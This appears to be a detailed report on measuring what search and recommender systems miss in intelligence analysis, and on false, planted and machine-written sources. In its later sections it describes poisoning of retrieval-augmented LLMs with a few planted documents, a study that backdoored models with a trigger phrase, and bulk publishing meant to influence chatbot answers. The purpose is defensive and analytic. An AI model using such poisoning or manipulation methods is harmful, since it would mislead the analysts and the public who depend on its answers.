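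The classic measurement of this problem is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), a study of two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. Their documents, just under 40,000 of them or about 350,000 pages, were held in STAIRS, an IBM system that searched for words and combinations of words. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked.

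The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied. The 75% is therefore a minimum the lawyers thought they had reached, not an estimate they calculated.

Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant (precision), but they retrieved 20% of the relevant documents (recall). Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

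The true figure is probably below 20%. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had missed the documents. The estimates left out any relevant documents outside the sampled parts, which is why Blair and Maron describe their figures as maximum values.

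The searches failed mainly because nobody could predict which words the relevant documents would use. For a request about an accident, critics of the company used the word "accident", but people who had been involved, and might be to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Other documents discussed the technical fault without mentioning the accident. For another request, the researchers found four other names for a device called "trap correction", including "wire warp" and the "Roman circle method". They stopped searching after more than 40 hours because they had run out of time.

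Narrowing the searches made this worse. When a query returned thousands of documents, the paralegals added another required word, and each addition excluded some relevant documents. The searcher has to think of each word, and the document has to contain it. A five-word query therefore has ten conditions, and if each has a 70% chance of being met, the chance of retrieving a relevant document is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This estimate assumes the words are independent, so it is too low for words on the same subject, but recall still falls with every required word.

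Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were reassured by lists that were nearly 80% relevant. Precision averaged 85% on requests where the lawyer accepted the first results, against 79% overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The lawyers knew the case, and they were almost perfectly consistent when they judged the same documents twice. They could recognise an important document but couldn't list from memory all the ones they hadn't seen.

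The 20% is a poor forecast for a modern recommender, which may well connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation". The lawyers' overestimate of how much they had found is more likely to recur, because an analyst today still sees only the retrieved items. Euphemism is also more likely to remain a problem, because Arvenian officials who are preparing a port for missiles have even more reason than a negligent engineer to call it something else. Few researchers have repeated the measurement on this scale, perhaps partly because it took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

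### Professional analysts and the Ariane 501 explosion

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with seven to 30 years' experience, do a realistic task, which was to explain why Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996 and what the immediate consequences were. None had followed the subject closely. The analysts had about 2,000 documents and a tool that could search by keyword and sort by date or relevance. About 60% of the documents dealt with the accident, which made the collection far richer in relevant material than the Maren one. The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative.

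The results cover eight people, because one analyst investigated the wrong accident and another refused to finish without a printer.

| Analyst | Minutes spent | Documents in final search | Best nine: in search results | Best nine: opened | Inaccurate statements in briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
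| 2 | 73 | 161 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

All eight analysts missed some of the best documents without knowing it. Eight analysts and nine documents give 72 cases. In 29 the document was not in the analyst's final search results, in another 29 it was there but the analyst passed over it, and in 14 the analyst opened it. (These counts come from the paper's table, in which Analyst 5 opened two of the nine; the text gives six.) Better matching would have helped Analyst 9, whose search returned none of the nine, but it would have done almost nothing for Analyst 8, who had eight of them in his results and opened 12 other documents.

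The analysts chose what to open by title and date, which didn't reliably show whether a document was useful. "False computer command blamed in Ariane V failure" has a promising title, but it appeared two days after the explosion and contained mistakes. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software", from late July, was one of the nine.

Some of the analysts' errors came from documents they hadn't read. Analyst 6 reported that the Cluster programme, whose four scientific satellites were on the rocket, would end. A scientist had said so the day after the explosion. Within two months, newer articles reported that one or all of the satellites might be rebuilt, and later articles said that all four would be. None of the seven documents he opened had the update. He had stopped searching because the remaining titles suggested that he wouldn't learn anything new. Another analyst assumed that insurance would cover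 the satellites, but they were uninsured.

Only the last four analysts in the table relied on any of the nine documents for their briefings. They spent an average of 78 minutes and opened 22 documents, compared with 32 minutes and seven documents for the first four. They made no inaccurate statements, while the first four made six between them. Patterson and colleagues think persistence explains the difference, having found little support for nine other explanations. But they grouped the analysts after seeing what each had read, and each group had only four people, so we can't conclude that more reading caused fewer errors.

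Persistence also improved completeness less than the paper suggests. The researchers checked each briefing for 20 topics and report that the more persistent analysts left out an average of 6.75. However, the individual scores they print average 9 for that group and 9.5 for the other. The more persistent analysts avoided saying anything false, but they left out nearly as many topics as the others.

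### Sampling the unshown articles

Lawyers now routinely estimate what a search has missed. In technology-assisted review, software learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next, and the legal team has to decide when to stop. One measure of what was missed is elusion, the share of the unshown documents that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes it as precision in the unreviewed documents. For Maren it is 40 ÷ 9,800, or 0.4%.

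The system has missed 40% of the relevant material, even though that figure sounds excellent. When relevant articles are rare, elusion is low however bad the search is. If the staff showed the analyst nothing, elusion would still be only 1%.

Suppose the staff draws 500 of the 9,800 unshown articles at random and reads them, which takes nearly 17 hours. On average, the sample will contain two relevant articles. The chance that it contains none is roughly:

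(1 − 40 ÷ 9,800)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Because the staff never draws the same article twice, the probability is lower, at 12%. So about one time in eight, the sample contains no relevant articles and the staff may conclude that the system misses nothing.

If *n* randomly chosen items contain no relevant ones, then by the rule of three, the true share of relevant items (the elusion, *e*) is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 5%, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A sample of 500 with no relevant items therefore supports only the claim that elusion is below 0.6%, which allows for up to 59 missed articles. With 60 found, recall could be as low as 50%.

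The staff can use the rule in reverse to choose a sample size, by dividing 3 by the elusion they want to rule out. When the sample is a large part of the pile, this gives a larger sample than necessary, and they can read less by using Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula for a collection of fixed size. To rule out *m* or more misses among N unshown items with 95% confidence, it is enough to read a sample of N × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ m)) items and find nothing relevant.

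| Misses to rule out | Rule of three | Fixed-size formula | Reading time for the smaller sample | Recall if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 735 | 708 | 24 hours | At least 61% |
| 10 or more | 2,940 | 2,537 | 85 hours | At least 87% |
| Any at all | 29,400 | 9,310 | 310 hours | 100% |

To calculate recall, the staff must know how many relevant articles the list contained. It knows this for Maren because the analyst has judged all 200. If she had read only some, the staff would have to sample the list as well.

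Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that, for the guarantee to hold wherever the misses are, the number of articles read must grow roughly in proportion to N ÷ m, however the articles are chosen. Blair and Maron read less because they assumed they knew where relevant documents were likely to be, but this gave them only an upper limit on recall.

Most samples from the Maren pile will contain at least one relevant article, and these samples are hard to interpret too. If two of the 500 sampled articles are relevant, the best estimate is 39 misses in the whole pile, which happens to be close to the true number. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about seven misses to about 120, so recall could be anywhere from 33% to 90%.

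Legal teams once favoured samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate any share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". The two-point margin is the worst case, for shares near 50%. It would be useless if elusion, the share of unshown documents that are relevant, were only 0.4%, but at that level the same sample would be accurate to within about a quarter of a point. Reading the sample would take 80 hours.

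### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rules are heuristics, such as ending the review when new batches contain few relevant documents. Another heuristic, derived from the 2,399 sample, ends the review once reviewers have read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. On the Maren collection, they would read about a quarter of the week's articles before stopping. Heuristics can work well, but they give no guarantee. Lewis and colleagues contrast them with certification rules, which use a random sample to support a stated level of recall.

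Many supposed guarantees fail because teams repeat the test until they pass. In a common practice called "accept on zero", the team samples the unreviewed documents and stops if none is relevant. If the sample contains relevant documents, the team adds them to the training data, carries on and samples again later. Each extra test increases the chance of passing at least once by luck. With samples of 500 from the Maren pile, a system that never improved would have nearly a 50% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

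The same bias affects a rule that looks more careful. Suppose a team chooses ten relevant documents at random before the review starts, and stops when the review has found five of them, hoping to have found half of all the relevant documents. On average it will have found only 45%, because it stops the first time the sample suggests it has reached half.

Lewis and colleagues avoid this by working out beforehand how many of the chosen documents the review must find. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, it must find all 14 of 14, or 45 of 50. A review that had found only 80% of the relevant documents would have a 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, chance of having found all 14. But with one relevant article in 100, the Maren staff would have to read about 1,400 random articles to find 14 relevant ones, which would take 47 hours before the review begins.

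The staff also can't test a revised search on the sample that led them to revise it. If they find the notice about Quay 4 in their sample and add "quay" to the query, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping a review once it has answered its question, rather than when it reaches a target recall. In medical reviews of how accurate diagnostic tests are, the new rules gave results comparable to those of recall-based rules, with substantially fewer documents examined. This is closer to what a commander wants, which is an answer rather than all 100 articles. But an estimate of a test's accuracy tends to settle as studies accumulate, whereas one article placing the missile units in another district could overturn a conclusion drawn from 50 articles about the port. Analyst 6 in the Ariane study also stopped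 when he thought he had his answer.

### Using a language model to look for the misses

An LLM could read all 9,800 unshown articles in a few hours. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the irrelevant ones, the analyst would have about 100 false alarms to check, along with any relevant articles it found. That is far less work than reading 708 random articles, and more likely to recover something useful. But 1% may be optimistic, since GPT-4o's false-alarm rate in the threat-report test was 58%, although on harder material.

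Estimating recall this way is harder than finding extra articles. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their method to imperfect judges, but the staff must know the smallest share of relevant items the judge will catch. If the LLM is sure to catch at least 80% and the analyst confirms 32 of its finds, the original list missed at most about 40. Testing the LLM on the 60 articles already on the list could overstate the share it catches, because the recommender found those articles and they are probably the easier ones. An LLM that accepts all 60 might still reject the notice about the quay.

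The staff could instead have people sample what the LLM rejected, but the earlier sampling problem would return. Suppose the LLM has recovered 32 of the 40. Even if a sample of 500 from the rest contained nothing relevant, there could still be up to 58 misses, so the staff could claim a recall of only 61%, although the true figure is now 92%. The LLM improves recall without much reducing the sampling needed to demonstrate it. No published study appears to have tested LLM-assisted recall estimates on intelligence requirements.

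An LLM may be more useful for finding particular weaknesses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which software produces variants of relevant items, such as paraphrases or misspellings, and the staff counts how many the system fails to select. For Maren, the LLM could rewrite known relevant articles in the evasive language of a port official. The result would apply only to the kinds of rewriting the staff had thought of.

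### Where the method strains in intelligence work

These guarantees assume that the collection doesn't change. A lawsuit has a fixed set of documents, but more than 4,000 new articles arrive during the three working days the Maren staff spends reading a sample of 708. The staff could spread the reading over the 30 days of the requirement, at under six hours a week. The result would be an average over a month in which the sources, the queries and the analyst's criteria had all changed, and it would arrive after the commander had chosen a route. It would still help in deciding whether to trust the same system with the next requirement.

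The guarantees also depend on whoever reads the sample judging every article correctly. On Monday, the Maren analyst would have called the cancelled seafood festival irrelevant. If readers recognise only half of the relevant articles, the chance that they find none in a sample of 500 rises from 12% to about 36%. Having two people judge each article independently would reveal some of the disagreement but double the reading, and both may still reject an article whose importance nobody yet understands. Duncan and colleagues add that search tools give a narrow "keyhole" view of the data, so a reader may lack the surrounding material that would make an odd article meaningful.

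Recall also counts every relevant article equally. Blair and Maron's lawyers sorted theirs into vital, satisfactory and marginal, and an intelligence staff could do the same and report recall for the vital ones separately. But there may be only one vital article in the week. If it is the haulage firm's permit and it is missing from the list, overall recall could be 99% and the commander could still send the ships along the wrong route. The staff would have to read a random 95% of the unshown articles to have a 95% chance of finding that permit. The staff can use sampling to estimate how much its system tends to miss, but to find the permit somebody has to think of searching for haulage firms.

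## False, planted and machine-written sources

Because the recommender draws on public material, anyone who can publish can try to get an article onto the Maren analyst's list, and Arvenia has an obvious motive to do so. Arvenia does not need access to her computer or a copy of her requirement, because its officials can guess that foreign navies search for news about missiles at Maren.

Ranking doesn't protect her from false reports, because the scores measure whether an article is relevant to the question, not whether it is true. An assessor who applied TREC's test to a false report of launchers arriving at the port, and didn't know it was false, would mark it relevant. If Arvenia planted ten such reports and they replaced the ten irrelevant articles in the top 50, the precision measured by the staff would improve from 80% to 100%.

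Having an LLM judge the articles doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues tested LLMs on threat reports and found that the models struggled to tell correct information from incorrect. They recommend checking the output against outside databases and with human experts. A database can confirm the fingerprint of a malicious file, but no database records the current location of Arvenia's launchers.

### One report in forty newspapers

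Many false articles are honest mistakes. A resident of Maren may see a crane on a long trailer, take it for a launcher and post about it. A local newspaper repeats the post, a national one repeats the newspaper, and a foreign agency cites both. This is circular reporting, in which many outlets repeat one source and readers mistake the repetition for corroboration.

Counting copies of one report as independent reports can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose the staff puts the chance of a missile move at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report of a launcher is three times as likely to appear if the move is happening as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. Four independent reports would raise them to 81 to 4, or 95%. Four copies of one report should leave the chance at 43%, but software that counts articles, or an LLM that writes "several outlets report",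 will push the reader towards 95%.

A single database entry can spread in the same way. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, describes a Ukrainian engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine and found that all three coloured Crimea as Russian. He traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty and supplies thousands of applications. Lautman says none of this happened by accident, but Natural Earth's stated policy of drawing borders according to who controls the territory would explain the entry without any Russian manipulation. In either case, maps that copy the entry all count as one source.

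A deceiver can exploit the same copying. Once a false story has spread through fringe outlets, AI systems that collect and summarise their articles end up reinforcing it, as the national-security site Lawfare explains. Arvenia could plant a false story that missiles are going to Maren, or that the quay is closed for repairs.

Machine-written text can do harm even if everything in it is true. If the notice about Quay 4 would have ranked 60th, but 150 generated travel and shipping pages about Maren outrank it, it falls to 210th and drops off a list of 200. Whoever produced the pages may only have wanted advertising revenue.

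### Documents written for a search to find

Planted text can reach an AI system through the data that trained its model or through the searches it runs. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that the second route works on the live web and does not alter the model. It is also the more direct threat to a recommender, because a recommender takes in new articles every day.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and three colleagues added five documents aimed at one question to a database of millions, and the LLM then gave the false answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. This attack would be harder against an analyst. The system passed only its five best matches to the LLM, so the planted documents could fill every place, whereas a person reading the top 50 would see them among 45 others. The researchers also put their documents straight into the database, but Arvenia would first have to publish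 somewhere that the staff collects from.

Claims about training data need more caution. Researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, which is very different from teaching a model a false fact about a port. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* overstates the result when it cites this research as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size.

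Commercial firms are meanwhile improving ways to make AI systems more likely to find and cite their clients' pages. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell this service, called "generative engine optimisation". He doesn't accuse them of working for governments, but thinks a hostile state could easily use their methods. Lautman summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The agency planned to create imitation encyclopaedias and fake think tanks whose pages AI developers' software would collect. One plan aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are good evidence of what the agency intended, but they don't establish whether it worked, since a contractor has every reason to promise its client a lot.

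### Rankers and machine-written text

Several studies have found that neural rankers put machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. Methods that match words, such as BM25, show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

A later study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), challenges the idea that the bias is built into neural rankers. It tested 13 models on 14 collections in which human passages had LLM-written counterparts, and measured each kind of text's share of the top five places, with higher places given more weight. Five of the models had been trained on large sets of queries paired with passages that people had marked relevant. All five gave machine-written text the larger share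 on all 14 collections, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. That share averaged about 55% and was highest, at 67%, on a collection of COVID-19 research.

The other eight models varied in which text they favoured. Among the general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. The researchers then took three models that had not learned from relevance labels and gave them the same kind of training as the first five. All three shifted towards machine-written text. For one of them, the share of top places held by human text fell from 69% to 47% on a collection of web searches.

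Huang and colleagues suggest that the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so the model learns to score fluent text higher, and LLM text is very fluent. The training experiment is strong evidence that relevance labels cause the shift, but the evidence for fluency is weaker. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, fluency's correlation with the scores was never stronger than 0.033, which would account for at most about 0.1% of their variation. Some other property of the text probably matters more. Making the machine-written passages longer didn't remove the preference for them, but balancing the training examples did reduce it.

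The results suggest that a smooth machine-written rewrite has a slight advantage in ranking over a terse port notice. They don't show that a false article would outrank a true one, because the rewritten passages kept the meaning of the originals. A team that trains its own ranker on articles its analysts have saved could introduce this bias by accident and should test for it.

### The Pravda network

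The best-documented case of bulk publishing that reaches AI systems is a group of pro-Russian websites usually called the Pravda network, which has no connection with the newspaper. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data, it had more than 190 websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This is circular reporting on a large scale. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources for the network's German edition were Telegram channels, Centrum.cz reports. That edition has published more than 800,000 articles in three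 years, an average of about 730 a day, though it was down to about 100 a day this June.

The network's purpose is less certain. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing in bulk to influence what LLMs write. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by its researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this the network's "potential intent". The researchers inferred this partly from the network's websites, which are so awkward that hardly anyone would want to read them. The awkwardness is some evidence of that intent, but a cheap automated site meant for human readers would also be awkward.

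#### How much it affects answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic audit carried out the following month, found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, mostly while casting doubt on what it said. The researchers collected 416 answers by putting 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from Manchester and from Bern. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

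The audit attributes most of the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to the ten narrow questions, not the three about widely debunked claims. Nearly all came from Microsoft's Copilot, which implies that Copilot cited the network in roughly four in ten of its answers to the narrow questions. The 8% average therefore mostly reflects a serious problem with one product, and thirteen questions are too few to give a reliable overall rate. Riddle, a site that analyses Russian affairs, argues that the two studies don't contradict each other, because propaganda works best where other information is scarce. That seems right, although data voids and grooming aren't really rival explanations, since a publisher can look for a void and fill it.

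The audit concludes that ordinary users will rarely see such material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. Intelligence analysts ask such questions every day. The question about Maren is an example, because it is very specific and few large newspapers have a correspondent there.

Two studies from 2026 tested questions of this kind. Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Its researchers asked five models about them in three languages. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, gives the results:

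- 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions.
- 16.6% treated the claims as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed them.

OpenAI objected that the study used a model it had since retired and never offered in ChatGPT. Mistral said the researchers had tested its raw model, not the finished product with its extra checks. Both objections are fair for a ranking of chatbots, but an intelligence staff that builds its own system may well start from a raw model.

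The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk, tested current models on deliberately chosen data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. But Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and presented 28% as true, while Mistral flagged or contradicted 20% and presented 48% as true. Claude therefore presented a contested or false claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified statement that Russia had.

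These rates apply only to questions chosen because good sources were missing. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models scored highest in an Estonian test of 60 models on better-known propaganda, although another Claude model marked the answers. Nobody has a good estimate of how often people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the figure at 500,000 or more a month in the European Union. It multiplies survey results, population figures and Google search trends, so an error at any step makes the total wrong.

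### Ten experts and the fabricated reports

Palmieri and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that analysts may struggle to recognise a fabricated article by reading it. The experimenters trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on cybersecurity reports and had it write fake ones, each starting from the first sentence of a real report. Ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes.

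The participants called 206 of the 280 real texts genuine (74%) and 220 of the 280 fakes (79%). Overall, they were right 47.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts. Most of the fakes named products and methods of attack that were unrelated to each other, but the participants tended to accept them if the grammar was good.

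The participants couldn't use a search engine, so the experiment shows that experts can't reliably detect a fake from the text alone. It didn't test how they would do with an hour to check, and ten participants are too few to give a precise rate. But ALFRED's users took about 18 seconds to decide on an article, which is closer to the experiment's conditions than to careful checking. Current models also write far better than GPT-2.

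The researchers then fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach discovered in 2020, into software that turns reports into a database of linked facts. The software stored the false details with the true ones, and a later query returned both. An analyst who saw only the query result could not have checked the report's wording for signs that it was fake.

### Grading the source and the information separately

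Intelligence services have long dealt with unreliable informants by giving each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. A common version of the scale is:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
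| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The source and its information need separate grades, since even a reliable source is sometimes wrong and an unreliable one may be right. A recommender could show both grades beside each article, and the source's letter grade would warn the analyst about a website with a record of false stories.

The reliability letter doesn't show when a reliable source has started to lie. The port authority may have earned a B through years of accurate notices about fish landings, when it had no reason to deceive anyone. The letter also doesn't show when someone is impersonating a source. In 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated as fact an invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The story came from a report imitating the Romanian outlet Digi24 (Euronews, 2025).

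A new source, such as a resident who has never posted before, gets an F, which means that the source's reliability is unknown, not that it is poor. If the software hides everything rated below C, the analyst loses the residents' videos along with the propaganda. The number can also mislead, because a 1 requires independent confirmation and circular reporting looks like independent confirmation.

### Blocking known sites

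A staff can also exclude sources it knows to be hostile. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference), probably because the claims had reached other sites. Similarly, after Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK, according to The Decoder.

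NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that the company's source ratings and list of false claims together "completely eliminated" false answers. NewsGuard sells both, and it tested them on known Russian claims. A list of known claims can't include one that Arvenia has yet to invent. Blocking can also deprive analysts of evidence, because what a hostile government wants people to believe can itself be evidence. It may be better to collect the material, label it and exclude it from any count of confirming reports.

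### Finding the first publication and counting copies once

To recognize circular reporting, an analyst needs to know where a story started. Software can sort the versions by date, follow their links and citations, and look for earlier uses of the same picture. These methods work well against recycled material. For example, if a video of a launcher on the coast road first appeared during last year's exercise, an image search may find the original in seconds.

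The trail often ends before it reaches the first post. That post may have been in a closed group, or its author may have deleted it, and a website can put a false date on a page. The earliest copy the staff collected may therefore not be the original. Even a complete trail only shows who published the claim first, and the claim may still be false. The Foundation to Battle Injustice was easy to identify as the origin of its stories, but the models still misidentified it as a human rights group.

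Once the software has traced the copies, it can group them and count them as one source. In the example above, that would keep the staff's estimate at 43% instead of 95%. Grouping by wording catches reprints but misses rewrites, and an LLM can produce 40 differently worded versions of one story very cheaply. Grouping by claim catches the rewrites, but it also merges reports from two residents who separately saw the same vehicle. So the software should show why it grouped the articles and let the analyst split the group.

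Evidence other than published stories is harder to fake in bulk. Arvenia can publish 40 stories about launchers at Maren, but making the railway's delays and a foreign company's satellite images agree with them would be much harder. The staff already ask for such evidence in their SIRs. A determined deceiver could still mislead them by closing the quay and parking dummy launchers beside it.

### Sourcing rules

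As a further check, the American directive on sourcing, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite the sources behind a finished report. ICD 203, on analytic standards, instructs them to describe what affects a source's credibility, including possible deception, the age of the information, and the source's access and motives. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence added a standard for citing publicly and commercially available information.

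Under these rules, a reviewer can go back to the original and an analyst has to consider who wrote it. But the rules apply to the finished report, so they don't stop planted articles from crowding good ones off the recommended list. An analyst can also follow them perfectly and still be wrong. A reviewer could approve accurate citations to four newspapers without knowing that all of them had copied the same post about a crane.

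## Design choices that help analysts, and how to test them

Sourcing rules take effect only when a report is nearly finished. Designers can act earlier by changing what the Maren analyst sees on the screen or the order in which she works. Many of these changes reduce one kind of error but increase another, or take time she doesn't have. Researchers have tested few of them on working intelligence analysts.

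### Explaining why an article is on the list

The simplest explanation shows which words raised an article's rank. For BM25, this can be exact. Of the opinion column's 12.1 points, about 6.1 came from "missile", 3.2 from "Maren", 1.9 from "port" and 0.8 from "Arvenia". The software can also show the effect of removing "missile" from the query. The column would fall to 5.9 points, and the notice about Quay 4, which doesn't contain the word, would rank above it with 7.4. Embedding scores don't divide up by word, and an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its ranking.

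A broader definition comes from CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, a 2021 report from a research centre that the British intelligence agencies partly fund. It treats explanation as the process by which people and AI systems establish and maintain common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The report distinguishes three levels of "why":

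- A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together, such as a closed quay, night convoys and new fencing.
- A belief gives a reason for the cluster, for instance that crews need the quay's ramp to unload launchers.
- A policy justifies the belief and connects it with action, such as requesting a satellite image of the quay.

Highlighted keywords reach only the first level. The report recommends explanations that cover relevant causes and features, suit their audience, involve the recipient and, where necessary, help them act.

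In a later paper, *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (2022), Baber, McCormick and Apperly go further and argue that people should be able to challenge an explanation as well as receive it. The Maren analyst might dispute a feature because the "launcher" in the photograph is a crane. Or she might accept that a quay is closed but dispute its relevance, because the port closes that quay for dredging every spring. They found that few AI systems allow either kind of challenge. A recommender could do so by letting her strike out a reason and immediately see how the list changes.

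Baber and colleagues offer little evidence that following this framework improves decisions. They describe an experiment on a related problem, in which people chose how to relieve congestion on a road network and compared their answers with a computer's suggestions. Participants commonly missed that the computer was dealing with a different slip road or had misread the traffic graph. Baber and colleagues consider such errors especially troublesome when the computer is right more than 80% of the time but not always, because people then have to check every suggestion carefully. The top 50 of the Maren list has 80% precision, which is on the edge of that range. A report of a launcher at the wrong port is the same sort of mistake, and highlighting "launcher" and "port" would make it harder to spot.

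Explanations can also make over-reliance worse. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. GPT-4's reasons for predictions about income and reoffending did not make people more accurate. An explanation is safer when it directs the analyst to something she can check. The software could show, beside each article, the passage that matched, the SIR it might answer, and the date and place of the event, which may differ from those of publication.

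Few prototypes have been tested with their intended users. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) interviewed analysts about what they needed explained and used the answers to design a conversational search tool for criminal investigations. They left an experiment with intelligence analysts for future work.

### Controls for redirecting the system

An analyst who can see that a list is wrong also needs a way to change it. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) turned published research into requirements that engineers can write into a specification, grouped under ten themes. They worked for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The last column of the table below applies each theme to Maren.

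| Theme | What it asks for | On the Maren list |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Insight into the sources and calculations behind a recommendation | A log of sources and queries |
| Predictability | Signs of what the system will do next | Notice that tonight's run will add regional newspapers |
| Directing attention | Warnings about important changes | An alert when a closure date moves |
| Exploring the solution space | Several distinct options to compare | One list that assumes a missile move, another that assumes repairs |
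| Adaptability | More than one way to handle the unexpected | Word matching when the embedding model fails |
| Directability | Means to redirect, stop or override the system | A control that gives the railway more places |
| Calibrated trust | Signs of when to rely on the system | Past precision at each rank |
| Common ground | Shared goals and assumptions, kept up to date | The current PIR and SIRs above the list |
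| Information presentation | Displays that people can quickly understand | Reprints grouped under one heading |
| Design process | Work with users throughout | Interviews with analysts before coding starts |

Directability matters most when the analyst knows something the software doesn't, such as the strength of the ramp at Quay 4. She should be able to enter that fact and see the list change. ALFRED offers a limited form of this by letting analysts add keywords. The guide also requires a quick way to stop the automation. The staff would need this on the day the commander chose a route and the question about Maren lapsed.

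The system should also show users what it did not take into account. The pilots who chose Hanover did so without considering air traffic, although the researchers had told them what information the software used, so a general warning beforehand seems too weak. The label "Air traffic not checked" beside the word "Hanover" might have worked better. On the Maren screen, the equivalent would be "No sources in the regional language" beside the SIR about residents' sightings.

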